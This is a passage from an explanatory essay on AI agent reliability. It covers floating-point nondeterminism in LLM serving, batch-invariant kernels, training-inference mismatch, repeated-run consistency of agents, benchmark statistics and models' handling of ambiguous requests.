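A company that runs the travel agent can check few of these assumptions. To apply the bound on invented facts, it would need to know what share of the relevant facts appeared exactly once in the pretraining text, which developers of commercial models seldom release. It would also need to measure the model's miscalibration, which Kalai and Vempala concede is computationally intractable for many models. Kalai and colleagues need only a weaker measure, which an auditor can estimate by comparing the probabilities a model gives to samples of its training text and to its own output, but few customers have the access this requires. Even with all these numbers, the bound would still apply to the base model, not to the post-trained model the company uses, which reads timetables.

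Calibration also depends on both the model and the population of questions, so a proof or benchmark result for one population may not hold for part of it. Suppose the agent reports 80% confidence on each of 1,000 bookings. It is right on 85% of the 900 clear requests (765 bookings) and 35% of the 100 requests with an unclear date (35 bookings). That makes 800 correct bookings, so the agent is perfectly calibrated over all its customers. But it gets most of the bookings with an unclear date wrong while telling those customers it is 80% sure. Detecting this requires records of what those customers wanted.

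Finally, the theorems about text prediction all treat a model as a fixed probability distribution that always gives the same probabilities for the same text. The software that serves a deployed model can give different probabilities for the same text, even at temperature 0.

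## Why the same prompt gives different output

Even at temperature 0, the travel agent often writes different text when it gets the same prompt again. This happens because computers round the results when they add numbers, and the rounding depends on the order of addition, which depends on what else the server is doing at the time.

### Rounding and the order of addition

Computers usually store fractions as floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of significant digits, so the order of addition can change the result. For example, (0.1 + 1e20) − 1e20 gives 0, where 1e20 is a 1 followed by 20 zeros, because the 0.1 is lost when added to a number that large. But 0.1 + (1e20 − 1e20) gives 0.1. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Horace He, Thinking Machines Lab, September 2025) includes this example and another in which eight numbers whose exact sum is zero give 102 different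 totals, depending on the order in which the computer adds them. A language model computes the score of every token through a long series of floating-point additions.

GPUs, the chips that run most language models, have many cores that each add up part of a list. A common explanation for why the order of addition changes between two identical requests is that the cores finish in an unpredictable order and the GPU combines their totals as they arrive. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025), for example, attributes the order of addition to the scheduling of parallel threads.

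Thinking Machines Lab disputes this. Some GPU programs combine totals in order of arrival, but the forward pass, the computation that turns input text into next-token probabilities, normally uses none of them. Repeating the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU gives identical bits. A server that received the same requests in the same groups would therefore produce identical output.

In practice the groups change because kernels, the small GPU programs that do the arithmetic, divide up their sums differently for different batch sizes. A batch is a set of users' requests that a server processes together to make better use of the GPU, and its size changes as requests arrive and finish. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a kernel that adds up rows of four numbers on two cores. With one row, each core adds half of it, which gives (a + b) + (c + d). With four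 rows, each core takes whole rows and adds them from left to right, which gives ((a + b) + c) + d.

Suppose the computer keeps three significant digits and the row is 1000, 4, 4, 4. Adding from left to right gives 1004, which rounds to 1000, and the next two 4s are lost the same way, so the total is 1000. Adding in pairs gives 1000 + 8 = 1008, which rounds to 1010. The total for one customer's row depends on how many other customers are using the server. Customers can't see each other's requests, so the variation looks random to them. Servers that use other kinds of chip have the same problem.

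### Making the arithmetic independent of the batch

A kernel is batch-invariant if it gives a request bit-identical results whatever else is in the batch. To achieve this, Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the three operations in the forward pass that involve long sums.

The simplest is normalization, which rescales the list of numbers representing each token using the sum of their squares. A kernel normally gives each token's list to one core. When the batch is too small to occupy all the cores, a fast kernel splits each list among several of them, which changes the order of addition. The batch-invariant version never splits a list. This leaves some cores idle when the batch is small, but small batches finish quickly anyway.

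Matrix multiplication consists of many long sums of products. The kernel cuts the output into tiles and assigns each tile to a core. An output of 1,024 by 1,024 numbers makes only 64 tiles of 128 by 128, which is too few to keep a large GPU busy, so fast kernels also split the individual sums. For small batches, they may switch to a different hardware instruction that adds numbers in its own order. The batch-invariant kernel uses one tile size and one instruction for every batch, and is about 20% slower than NVIDIA's standard library.

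Attention, which combines information from all the earlier tokens in a text, is the hardest to fix. The server caches intermediate results for tokens it has already processed, and some kernels handle cached and new tokens separately. With blocks of 32 tokens, 80 cached tokens take three blocks and 48 new ones take two, but the same 128 tokens processed together take four. Writing the new results into the cache before the kernel starts removes this difference. The kernel must also split long texts among cores, and it normally chooses the number of pieces based on its other work, so it might divide 1,000 tokens into four pieces of 250 one time and two pieces of 500 another. The batch-invariant version fixes the size of the pieces, so 1,000 tokens always make three pieces of 256 and one of 232.

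To test the new kernels, Thinking Machines Lab prompted Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct-2507, a large open model, with "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0. With ordinary kernels, the model produced 80 distinct responses of 1,000 tokens each, and the most common appeared 78 times. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". With batch-invariant kernels, all 1,000 responses were identical throughout. The test used one prompt, but it is good evidence that batching caused the variation, since changing the kernels eliminated it.

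A separate speed test used a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, on one GPU. Generating 1,000 texts of about 100 tokens took 26 seconds with the standard version of vLLM, an open-source program for serving models. It took 55 seconds with the first batch-invariant version and 42 after an improvement to the attention kernel.

### How a rounding error becomes a different answer

A rounding difference changes the text only if it changes which token is most probable. Yuan and colleagues show a case where a model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% on one set-up, but gave "know" 46.64% and "have" 46.65% on another.

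*Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (Cooper, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) measured how often a model's two most probable next tokens are nearly tied. It tested Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen3-4B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B at temperature 0 on three types of NVIDIA GPU. The leading token was usually far ahead, but at about 1% of positions it was at most about 10% more probable than the runner-up. Changing the GPU typically altered the ratio between their probabilities by about 6%, which is enough to reverse the order in many of these near-ties.

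These figures imply that each token has roughly a 0.3% chance of changing. At that rate, an answer of 300 tokens has a 59% chance of containing at least one change, and an answer of 1,000 tokens has a 95% chance. Depending on the model and the question set, between 31% and 100% of answers differed between at least two of the GPU types. On a single GPU type, differences in batching alone changed up to 25% of answers.

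Each token becomes part of the input for every later one, so one different token can change the rest of the text. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) ran requests to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct one at a time and then again in changing batches. The two versions of an answer often matched for hundreds of tokens, but after the first difference, most differed again almost immediately. This comparison covers only wording, and differently worded answers may still agree on the facts, as the Feynman texts did about his birthplace.

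The risk is greater for reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer. One different word early on may lead such a model to use a different method, and its answer then depends on whether that method succeeds. Yuan and colleagues tested two reasoning models and two non-reasoning models, all with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They ran each at temperature 0 on 12 set-ups, which combined two types of GPU, two or four GPUs, and three batch sizes. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, the standard deviation across the set-ups was 9.15 percentage points for accuracy and about 9,200 tokens for the length of its answer to a given problem. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which isn't a reasoning model, the figures were 1.71 points and 211 tokens, though it could write at most 2,048 tokens and the reasoning models could write 32,768.

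The 9.15 points are less dramatic than they look because the competition has only 30 problems, so each is worth 3.3 points. On MATH500, a larger set of problems, the same model's accuracy had a standard deviation of about 1 point, even though more than 90% of its answers diverged somewhere. Rounding seems to change a model's working far more often than it changes its average score. But a stable average does little to help the travel company's customer, who gets only one answer.

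#### More precise arithmetic

These results come from BF16, a widely used 16-bit format in which the next number after 1 is about 1.008. In FP16, another 16-bit format, it is about 1.001. FP32 uses 32 bits and is far more precise. With FP32, only 2.2% of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's answers on MATH500 diverged, and its accuracy on AIME 2024 was the same on all 12 set-ups. But FP32 roughly doubles memory use and running time. Yuan and colleagues therefore propose LayerCast, which stores the model's weights in 16 bits and converts them to 32 bits just before each multiplication. With LayerCast, fewer than 3.4% of answers diverged, and memory use was 34% lower than with full FP32. Yuan and colleagues recommend that researchers comparing models sample several answers per question and report error bars, or use FP32 if they do only one run at temperature 0.

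More precision makes changed tokens rarer but doesn't eliminate them. Cooper and colleagues found that the number of near-ties is roughly proportional to the size of the gap that counts as a near-tie, so reducing the rounding noise tenfold reduces the number of changed tokens only tenfold. Their method, ReproFuse, uses 32-bit arithmetic and fixes the order of addition in the matrix multiplications on every GPU. It removed all differences between GPU types except in one answer from Qwen3-4B, which still reached the same final result. It also ran 1.17 to 3.1 times as fast as LayerCast.

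#### Do mixture-of-experts models add another source?

Many large models are mixtures of experts. In each layer, a router scores a set of subnetworks, called experts, and sends each token to the few with the highest scores. When two scores are nearly equal, a tiny rounding error can send a token to a different expert, which may change the result much more than the error itself would. *Variational Routing* (2026) added negligible noise to a model's internal values and found that the choice of experts shifted considerably in some layers. Because the noise was added deliberately, the experiment shows that routing is sensitive to small changes, but not how often rounding changes it.

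Some mixture-of-experts designs also limit how many tokens an expert can take from a batch. The experts that process one customer's token can then depend on what other customers have sent (*DiFR*, 2025). This would happen even with perfect arithmetic, so batch-invariant kernels alone can't prevent it. But not every mixture-of-experts model has this problem. The one in the Feynman test, a Qwen model, gave identical output once the arithmetic was fixed.

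### Deterministic modes in open software

Within weeks of the Thinking Machines Lab article, the developers of SGLang, another open-source serving program, released a deterministic mode. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reported that the mode took 34% longer on average to run Qwen3-8B with two of its three attention kernels. The mode didn't yet support mixture-of-experts models or splitting a model over more than two GPUs.

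Support is much broader in late 2026. SGLang's *Deterministic Inference* includes instructions for a mixture-of-experts model, Qwen3-30B-A3B. vLLM's *Batch Invariance* still calls its mode a beta version, but lists support for chips from NVIDIA, AMD and Intel and successful tests on large models such as DeepSeek-V3.1 and gpt-oss-120b. Both programs can also repeat output at temperatures above 0 if the user supplies the same seed, a number that determines the random draws. A company can therefore use several seeds to get varied answers and reproduce any of them later.

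Making output repeatable can slow a model much more than the first tests suggested. Zhao and colleagues found that vLLM's batch-invariant mode cut the number of tokens generated per second by up to 74% in tests on three large models, Qwen3-235B-A22B, DeepSeek-V3 and Hy3. *IsoMoE* (2026) cites a loss of up to 52% for Llama-3 models in SGLang. The slowdown can also affect customers who don't need repeatable output. When Gond and colleagues added one deterministic request to ten ordinary ones in SGLang, the whole batch had to use the slower kernels, and the total speed was 415 tokens per second instead of 931. Most of these figures are worst cases from researchers who were proposing faster alternatives, so a typical loss is probably smaller.

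One of those alternatives is to keep the fast kernels and control the batches. Zhao and colleagues' system, CoRun, processes each prompt separately, then pads every batch to a fixed size with dummy requests so that the kernels always add numbers in the same order. It generated 15% to 324% more tokens per second than vLLM's batch-invariant mode. But it wastes most of its work when few requests are active, so it suits large evaluations better than a booking service with little traffic. Gond and colleagues' system, LLM-42, generates tokens with the fast kernels, then recomputes them in groups of fixed size. If a token differs, LLM-42 goes back to the last one that matched. It checks only the requests that need repeatable output.

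Batch size is one of several things that change on a server. The server may process a long prompt in pieces or all at once, and it may reuse cached results or recompute them. *Vosti* (Qin, Du and colleagues, 2026) varied all of these on one NVIDIA H200 GPU and compared every token score bit by bit. The table totals the results over 784 comparisons per model. FlashAttention 3 and Triton are two implementations of attention.

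| Mode | Identical results, Llama3.1-8B | Identical results, Gemma3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| vLLM, default | 36% | 10% |
| vLLM, batch-invariant, FlashAttention 3 | 100% | 27% |
| vLLM, batch-invariant, Triton | 100% | 57% |
| SGLang, default | 34% | 17% |
| SGLang, deterministic, FlashAttention 3 | 100% | 37% |
| SGLang, deterministic, Triton | 51% | 43% |

The test is strict, because most differences in the last bits of a score don't change the chosen token. Gemma 3 is also missing from vLLM's list of tested models. Still, a company that switches on a deterministic mode should test it with its own model and settings. Qin and colleagues also built a serving program, Vosti, with a machine-checked proof that none of these variations affects the scores. Vosti passed all 784 comparisons on each of seven models, but it runs on a single GPU and doesn't support mixture-of-experts models.

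None of these modes guarantees the same output on different hardware. Qin and colleagues' proof assumes a fixed model, chip, compiler and number format, and CoRun's guarantee has similar conditions. Spreading a model over more GPUs also changes the order of addition, because each GPU computes part of every sum. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (2025) addresses this by adding the partial sums in the same tree-shaped order for any number of GPUs. A customer whose requests go to several providers, or to a mixture of old and new chips, has no guarantee of identical output.

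### Why mismatched arithmetic can spoil training

Rounding also affects reinforcement learning. Developers usually generate the model's answers with fast serving software and compute its updates with separate training software. Both use the same weights but add numbers in different orders, so they assign slightly different probabilities to the same token.

The standard update assumes that the serving and training software give each token the same probability. Suppose the serving software gives a token 0.10 and the training software gives it 0.05. The token then appears in the sampled answers twice as often as the training software's probabilities imply, so it has too much influence on the update. Importance weighting, a common correction, multiplies the token's contribution by 0.05/0.10, or one half. Most gaps are far smaller, but *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement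 Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) reports occasional tokens in a Qwen3-1.7B run whose two probabilities differed by a factor of nearly three.

The same paper tested whether the mismatch alone can ruin training. It reports two training runs of Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. One used ordinary vLLM, and the other used serving software that matched the training software bit for bit. With vLLM, the average reward fell from 0.574 to 0.255 after about 280 steps. With the matched software, it kept rising and reached 0.753. Thinking Machines Lab saw a similar collapse in a smaller model when it used neither matching arithmetic nor a correction. Either one was enough to keep that run stable.

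In *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16*, Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue that corrections leave part of the problem unsolved. Even a perfectly weighted update improves the model as the training software computes it, which differs from what the serving software computes for customers. They propose using FP16 instead of BF16 in both programs. FP16 is eight times as precise but covers a narrower range of numbers, so developers must rescale some values during training. In their experiments, which included a mixture-of-experts model and one with 14 billion parameters, this nearly eliminated the mismatch and made training more stable. For mixtures of experts, *FP8-RL* (2026) describes another remedy, recording the experts chosen during sampling and using the same ones in training.

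Removing the mismatch doesn't always bring a visible benefit. *IsoExec* (Jiang, 2026) describes aligning the two programs for Qwen3.5-35B-A3B. Each training step took 25% longer, and the reward didn't improve meaningfully over 50 steps. Fifty steps may be too few to tell, since Qwen3-30B-A3B began to collapse much later. But Jiang also cites a GLM-5.2 run that collapsed at around step 20 and a matched run that stayed stable, so the danger depends on the model and the set-up.

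### A repeatable agent can still be wrong

Even a deterministic mode that works perfectly would only make the travel agent choose the 11th every time, whether or not that is correct. Qin and colleagues make the same point with the extreme example of a serving program that returns zeros for every request, which is deterministic but useless.

The guarantee also covers only prompts that are identical to the last character. "Book my usual flight for Friday" and "book the usual flight on Friday" are different inputs, so they may lead to different bookings. The user may not even see the difference between two prompts. Cooper and colleagues noticed that the standard prompt format for Llama 3.2 inserts the current date. When their tests ran past midnight, up to 37.6% of answers differed for this reason alone, and the hardware appeared to be the cause.

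An agent's input also includes the results its tools return. If a seat sells out or a search result carries a new timestamp between two runs, the model receives different text and may act differently, even if its arithmetic is exactly repeatable. To replay a run, an engineer therefore has to save the tool results and feed them back to the agent. Replaying helps find the cause of a past mistake, but a live agent still has to work with data that keeps changing.

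## How much agents vary when a task is repeated

Rounding differences, random draws and changing tool results all affect a deployed agent's runs at the same time. Researchers measure their combined effect by giving an agent the same task several times and comparing the runs.

An average score doesn't show this effect. The two imaginary agents both succeed 60% of the time, but the predictable one, which always solves the same six tasks out of ten, has a pass^5 of 0.60, while the erratic one, which has a 60% chance on every task, has a pass^5 of 0.08. Rabanser and colleagues measure outcome consistency by averaging (2p − 1)² over tasks, where p is the success rate on each task. The predictable agent scores 1 on this measure and the erratic one scores 0.04.

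The erratic agent would score 0.04 only over a very large number of runs. In a short test, chance makes some tasks look more consistent than they are, which raises erratic agents' scores. With five runs per task, the expected score is (2p − 1)² + 4p(1 − p)/5, which is 0.23 for this agent.

### Fifteen models, five runs per task

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, from GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. They ran each model five times on every task in two benchmarks. One, GAIA, has 165 questions that require web browsing, file handling and several steps of reasoning. The other consists of 26 airline customer-service tasks from τ-bench. They set the temperature to 0, except for reasoning models, which don't offer that setting and ran at their providers' defaults.

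Outcome consistency was low for every model, and the newest models weren't always better on both τ-bench and GAIA. *New Paper*, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan's summary of the study's first version, put outcome consistency between 30% and 75% across 14 models. The researchers later corrected a mistake in the calculation, so that range is only approximate. Across models released over 24 months, the study's overall reliability score rose moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA, while accuracy rose steadily on both.

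Smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones, or more so. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models can solve a task in more ways and so vary more. The measure may also contribute, since a weak model that fails a hard task every time scores as perfectly consistent. Some models scored higher for consistency on GAIA's harder questions, probably because they kept failing them.

The agents tended to choose similar kinds of action in each run, but in a different order. Their use of computing resources also varied a good deal, especially on GAIA. Several models did much worse on GAIA when the instructions were paraphrased, although most coped well with tools that failed at random.

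#### Confidence at the end of a run

After each run, the researchers asked the agent to rate its confidence from 0 to 100. Calibration was noticeably better in recent models, particularly Claude models, and Claude Opus 4.7 was underconfident on GAIA. But all the agents were badly overconfident on τ-bench.

Discrimination, or how well a model's confidence separates its successes from its failures, improved less evenly. On GAIA, most models discriminated modestly well, but recent models were no better than older ones, and some were worse. On τ-bench, recent models had generally improved, but from a very low level. Keeping only the most confident runs raised accuracy modestly for Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 and hardly at all for most other models. A model's calibration can improve because its average confidence moves closer to its overall success rate, even if it gets no better at predicting which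 tasks it will fail.

Faulty answer keys can make an agent look more overconfident than it is. An earlier review found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench, so Rabanser and colleagues used only the other 26. They found that accuracy and calibration were clearly better on the corrected set than on the original, but consistency didn't reliably improve. Suppose an agent reports 90% confidence and is right 90% of the time, but the answer key marks a fifth of its correct answers wrong. It will score 72% and seem overconfident by 18 points. If the key makes these errors on the same tasks in every run, though, the agent will look just as consistent as before.

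#### Is consistency worth measuring?

The study covers only two benchmarks, each with one scaffold, the program that connects a model to its tools and feeds back the results. A different scaffold could change the findings. Running at temperature 0 may also make agents look more consistent than they are in normal use.

An agent that is always right is also always consistent, so better models could make it unnecessary to study variance between runs. Rabanser and colleagues reply that agents doing high-stakes work alone would need 99.9% to 99.999% accuracy before unpredictable failures stopped mattering. They acknowledge that progress could be fast, since extending the current trend in a straight line would give perfect reliability in three years. But they doubt this will happen, because they expect each tenfold reduction in failures to be about as hard as the last.

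Another objection is that people don't always want consistency. A writing assistant that produced the same story every time would be little use, and an agent that tries different approaches may solve a problem that stops a more rigid one. Rabanser and colleagues accept this and suggest leaving out any measure that doesn't fit the use. The travel company's customers, for example, need the right flight every time but don't care whether the agent checks prices or seats first.

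### Which parts of a run change

In *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, Yagubyan (2026) looked more closely at individual tool calls. Six models, including GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Llama 3.3 70B, did each of 19 office tasks ten times at temperature 1. In one type of task, the agent had to find an email, look up its sender and schedule a meeting. The simulated tools always returned the same result for the same call, so all the variation came from the models.

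To compare two runs, Yagubyan counted the edits needed to turn one list of tools into the other, divided by the length of the longer list, and subtracted the result from 1. This similarity averaged 0.87. The arguments, the details an agent gives a tool, such as a date or a search phrase, varied more. On average, two runs had 69% of their arguments in common at each step. Fewer than 5% of the final messages matched exactly.

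This seems to contradict the finding that agents take similar actions in varying order, but task length probably explains the difference. Even Yagubyan's hardest tasks took only about three tool calls on average, which leaves little to reorder, while GAIA questions allow many routes to an answer.

Deliberately vague requests, such as "Help me prepare for my meetings tomorrow", reduced agreement on arguments from 72% to 52%. Models did not differ significantly on this measure, in the statistical sense, so clearer instructions may improve consistency more than switching models.

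Model-task combinations with a stable tool order succeeded in 90% of runs, compared with 61% for the rest. Agreement on arguments didn't predict success, but varying arguments are not always harmless, although Yagubyan concludes that they are. The travel agent's bookings for the 11th and the 18th could come from the same tools in the same order, with only the date argument different. Tool order and success are also linked partly because the scoring fails any run that leaves out a required tool.

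### When agreement is a sign of a right answer

If an agent behaves the same way in every run, its answer is more likely to be right. Mehta (2026), in *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, gave 200 questions to Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Each question required facts from two passages, which the agent had to search for and read. Each model answered every question ten times at temperature 0.7, for a total of 8,000 runs.

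When a model used at most two different sequences of actions in its ten runs of a task, it was right 82% to 87% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 41% to 65% when it used four or more. The AUROC for detecting wrong answers with each model's best consistency measure ranged from 0.62 for Claude to 0.78 for Gemini. Answering only when three runs agreed raised accuracy to about 88% for Llama, GPT-5 and Claude, but left 38% to 46% of questions unanswered. Gemini's accuracy rose by only about one percentage point.

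Much of this link comes from difficulty, because easy questions tend to produce both agreement between runs and right answers. Mehta therefore grouped the questions by how often the four models answered them correctly. Among the 132 easy questions, consistent behaviour still went with higher accuracy for every model except Claude, which was right more than 90% of the time whether or not it behaved consistently.

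Models behaved consistently in 61 cases on the 36 hard questions, and the automatic grader marked the answer wrong in 52 of them. About 30% of those 52 answers were right in substance, such as "Pasek and Paul" where the answer key had "Pasek & Paul", although only one person checked them. Under a more lenient grading rule, accuracy was 9 to 16 points higher when models behaved consistently, even on hard questions. A high error rate was likely anyway, because Mehta defined hard questions as those the models got right less than 40% of the time.

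That still leaves about 36 wrong answers in 61 consistent cases, and rerunning the agent would not have exposed them. This problem may grow as models become more consistent. Consistent errors made up 25% of all errors by Llama, the least consistent of the four models, but 61% of all errors by Claude, the most consistent.

### How a stable average can hide unstable tasks

On some benchmarks, the overall score barely changes between runs. *MM-ToolSandBox* (Ma, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 258 tasks that involve pictures, with more than 500 tools available. The researchers repeated the entire test three times with GPT-5.4 and Kimi 2.6, which each solved about 41% of the tasks. The standard deviation of the score was 1.2 points for GPT-5.4 and 0.7 for Kimi.

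The total number of successes can stay steady while individual results change, because new successes offset new failures. Suppose separate coin tosses decided 39 of the 258 tasks in every run, and the other 219 never changed. The number of successes would have a standard deviation of √(39 × ¼), or 3.1 tasks, which is 1.2% of 258. GPT-5.4's spread is therefore what we would expect if about 15% of its results were decided by coin toss, though three runs give only a rough estimate.

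*Autonomous Data Processing using Meta-Agents* (Khurana, 2026) reports results for individual tasks from three models that answered the same 100 database questions three times at temperature 0.

| Model | Tasks passed in each run | Passed every time | Failed every time | Changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 56, 51, 50 | 38 | 41 | 21 |
| DeepSeek-3.2 | 60, 60, 64 | 49 | 29 | 22 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 68, 70, 70 | 65 | 28 | 7 |

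DeepSeek-3.2 passed exactly 60 tasks in two of its three runs, but it passed only 49 tasks in all three. If a coin toss decided each of the 22 tasks whose results varied between runs, the number passed per run would have a standard deviation of 2.3 tasks, the same as Khurana measured.

Long tasks can produce a much wider gap between occasional and dependable success. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, tested three open models on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software repairs. They ran each model with two scaffolds and two temperature settings, ten times per combination, which produced 60,000 trajectories. With one scaffold, DeepSWE-preview solved 34.4% of the tasks on an average attempt. It solved 52.9% at least once in five attempts, but only 15.5% in all five. For Devstral-2, a stronger model, the corresponding figures were 63.5%, 76.2% and 49.1%.

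Setting the temperature to 0 never reduced the spread of scores in these tests, and it cut DeepSWE-preview's accuracy by 11 points with one of the scaffolds. But in Mehta's small trial of 20 questions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro repeated identical actions in all five runs at temperature 0. Rounding differences have many more chances to change a token during a long software repair.

### Easy questions asked many times

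The gap between one success and repeated success also appears in newer models on much simpler tasks. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) presents 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families, each with an original and three close variants. Kelly and colleagues tested 18 models, 16 of which came out after question collection ended in July 2026. The models answered in a single turn without tools, so the test measures models rather than agents.

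The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. Kelly and colleagues also estimated the chance that a model would get all 16 tries right on a family of four questions, with four tries per question. The five models averaged 85.8%, and the best reached 92.4%. The researchers collected six answers per question and scored each question by the share of all possible sets of four answers that were entirely correct. This measure is demanding because a single wrong answer among the six cuts that question's score to one third.

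If a model had a 97% chance of answering each question correctly and failed at random, it would get all 16 tries right in only 61% of families. The actual average is much higher because the errors cluster on certain questions. Visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers, and giving the models more time to reason helped much less with visual perception than with text.

These scores don't show how often models fail easy questions in general, because Kelly and colleagues kept a question only if at least one model in an earlier group got it wrong at least once. That group included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. On the original questions, individuals working with pen and paper were right 90.8% of the time. Each person answered a question only once, so the study doesn't show whether people would be more consistent than the models.

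### How many runs a fair comparison needs

If an agent solves 31% of a benchmark and a modified version solves 33%, the modification may have had no effect. In tests by Bjarnason and colleagues, the best and worst of ten identical runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. In Mehta's simulation, comparing four models using one run per question ranked them in the wrong order 29% of the time.

#### Noise from the agent's runs

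The number of runs required depends on the standard deviation between runs, s, and the difference one wants to detect, d. By a standard approximation, an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, requires 15.7 × (s/d)² runs of each agent, so halving the difference quadruples the number of runs. With s = 1.5 points, about the level in the software tests, detecting a two-point difference takes 9 runs of each agent and detecting a one-point difference takes 36. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) cites the same two figures from a power analysis of the 60,000 trajectories.

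Smaller benchmarks need more runs because their scores average over fewer tasks. DeepSeek-3.2's score on 100 database questions had a spread of 2.3 points across runs, and detecting a two-point difference at that spread would take 21 runs.

#### Noise from the choice of tasks

Those numbers apply to a fixed set of tasks. A company wants to know how an agent will do on its own customers' requests, and a benchmark is at best a sample of similar requests. Rerunning the same tasks can't correct for a sample that is unusually easy or hard. The table shows the standard error, in percentage points, for the two agents that succeed 60% of the time, each tested on 100 randomly chosen tasks.

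| Agent | 1 run per task | 5 runs per task | 10 runs per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always solves the same six tasks in ten | 4.9 | 4.9 | 4.9 |
| Has a 60% chance on every task | 4.9 | 2.2 | 1.5 |

A tester learns nothing new about the predictable agent's average score by repeating the same tasks; only more tasks would help. Real agents lie between these extremes, so a tester with a fixed budget has to divide it between tasks and runs.

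Testing two agents on the same tasks removes much of the noise that task selection adds to their comparison. Suppose agent A solves 60 of 100 tasks, and agent B solves the same 60 plus six more. The standard error of the six-point difference is 2.4 points. If each agent were tested on a separate random sample of 100 tasks, it would be 6.8 points. The benefit shrinks when the agents succeed on different tasks. If B solves 16 tasks that A fails but fails 10 that A solves, the difference is still six points, but its standard error is 5.1 points.

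*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns that a statistical test comparing one run of each method describes only those two runs and can't establish that the methods differ. A paired test over many tasks accounts for random variation on individual tasks, but it can miss a problem that affects a whole run, such as a slow server that makes tools time out. Repeating the full set of tasks at different times helps reveal such problems.

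#### Noise from the grader

When another model grades the runs, some of the apparent variation may come from the grader. Ma and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 grade the same trajectories three times. The scores had a standard deviation of 0.95 points for GPT-5.4 and 0.79 for Kimi 2.6, close to the 1.2 and 0.7 they found when they repeated the entire test. Much of the small variation they measured could therefore come from inconsistent grading.

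Changing the grader had a larger effect. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 48.8% with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the grader, 53.5% with Gemini 3.0 Flash and 58.5% with Qwen 3.5-397B. The ranking of the agents hardly changed, but the Qwen grader scored other Qwen models noticeably more leniently. Averaging repeated grades reduces a grader's random errors but not its strictness or its bias towards particular models. To measure strictness, Ma and colleagues asked three experts to judge 100 trajectories. A majority of the experts passed 44 of them, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed 34.

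## What models and agents do with ambiguous requests

Designers of repeated-run benchmarks usually try to give each task one intended outcome, but people's own requests are often less complete. For *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) collected two weeks of queries from three junior researchers using a deep research agent, which searches the literature and writes a long report. Of the 203 rewrites the junior researchers needed to get satisfactory answers, 176 added information missing from the original query, most often the period, place, population or field they had in mind.

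### Kinds of ambiguity

*Knowing but Not Showing* (Su and Cardie, 2026) sorts ambiguous questions into six main types. The table gives the paper's examples, then two problems that arise when an agent has to act, with examples for the travel agent.

| What is unclear | Example | Why it is unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Time | "Who was the president?" | The answer depends on the year. |
| Shared name | "Who is Ben Stone?" | Several unrelated characters have this name. |
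| Version | "Who played Annie?" | The 1982, 1999 and 2014 versions had different actresses. |
| Scope | "Where did fighting happen in WWI?" | The answer could be a continent, a front or a single battle. |
| Word meaning | "What is the flower of the dead in Spanish?" | The user may want a translation or the name of a symbolic flower. |
| Place | "When does MasterChef Junior start in 2018?" | The American and British dates differ. |
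| Missing parameter | "Book me a flight to Madrid." | The request gives no date. |
| Conflicting constraints | "Book a non-stop flight that changes planes in Paris." | No flight can satisfy both conditions. |

### Models recognize some ambiguity but rarely ask

Su and Cardie tested ten models on 1,000 questions from AmbigQA, a dataset of factual questions in which annotators marked those with several readings. The sample had 575 ambiguous questions and 425 clear ones. They asked each model to answer the questions and, in a different prompt, to say whether each one was ambiguous. They scored the answers for accuracy, and a separate model recorded whether each reply contained an answer, a refusal or a clarifying question.

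Seven of the ten models Su and Cardie tested answered more than 95% of the ambiguous questions, and the other three answered 86% to 93%. Claude 3.5 Haiku asked for clarification most often, on 4.9% of the ambiguous questions, but it also asked on 5.4% of the clear ones. Seven models asked for clarification on fewer than 1% of the ambiguous questions. Yet when asked to judge whether questions were ambiguous, every model except GPT-4 recognized at least 55% of the ambiguous ones.

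| Model | Ambiguous questions it called ambiguous | Clear questions it called ambiguous | Ambiguous questions on which it asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 80% | 62% | 0.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 76% | 52% | 0.3% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 70% | 68% | 1.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 69% | 62% | 4.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | 30% | 2.3% |
| GPT-4 | 15% | 6% | 0.5% |

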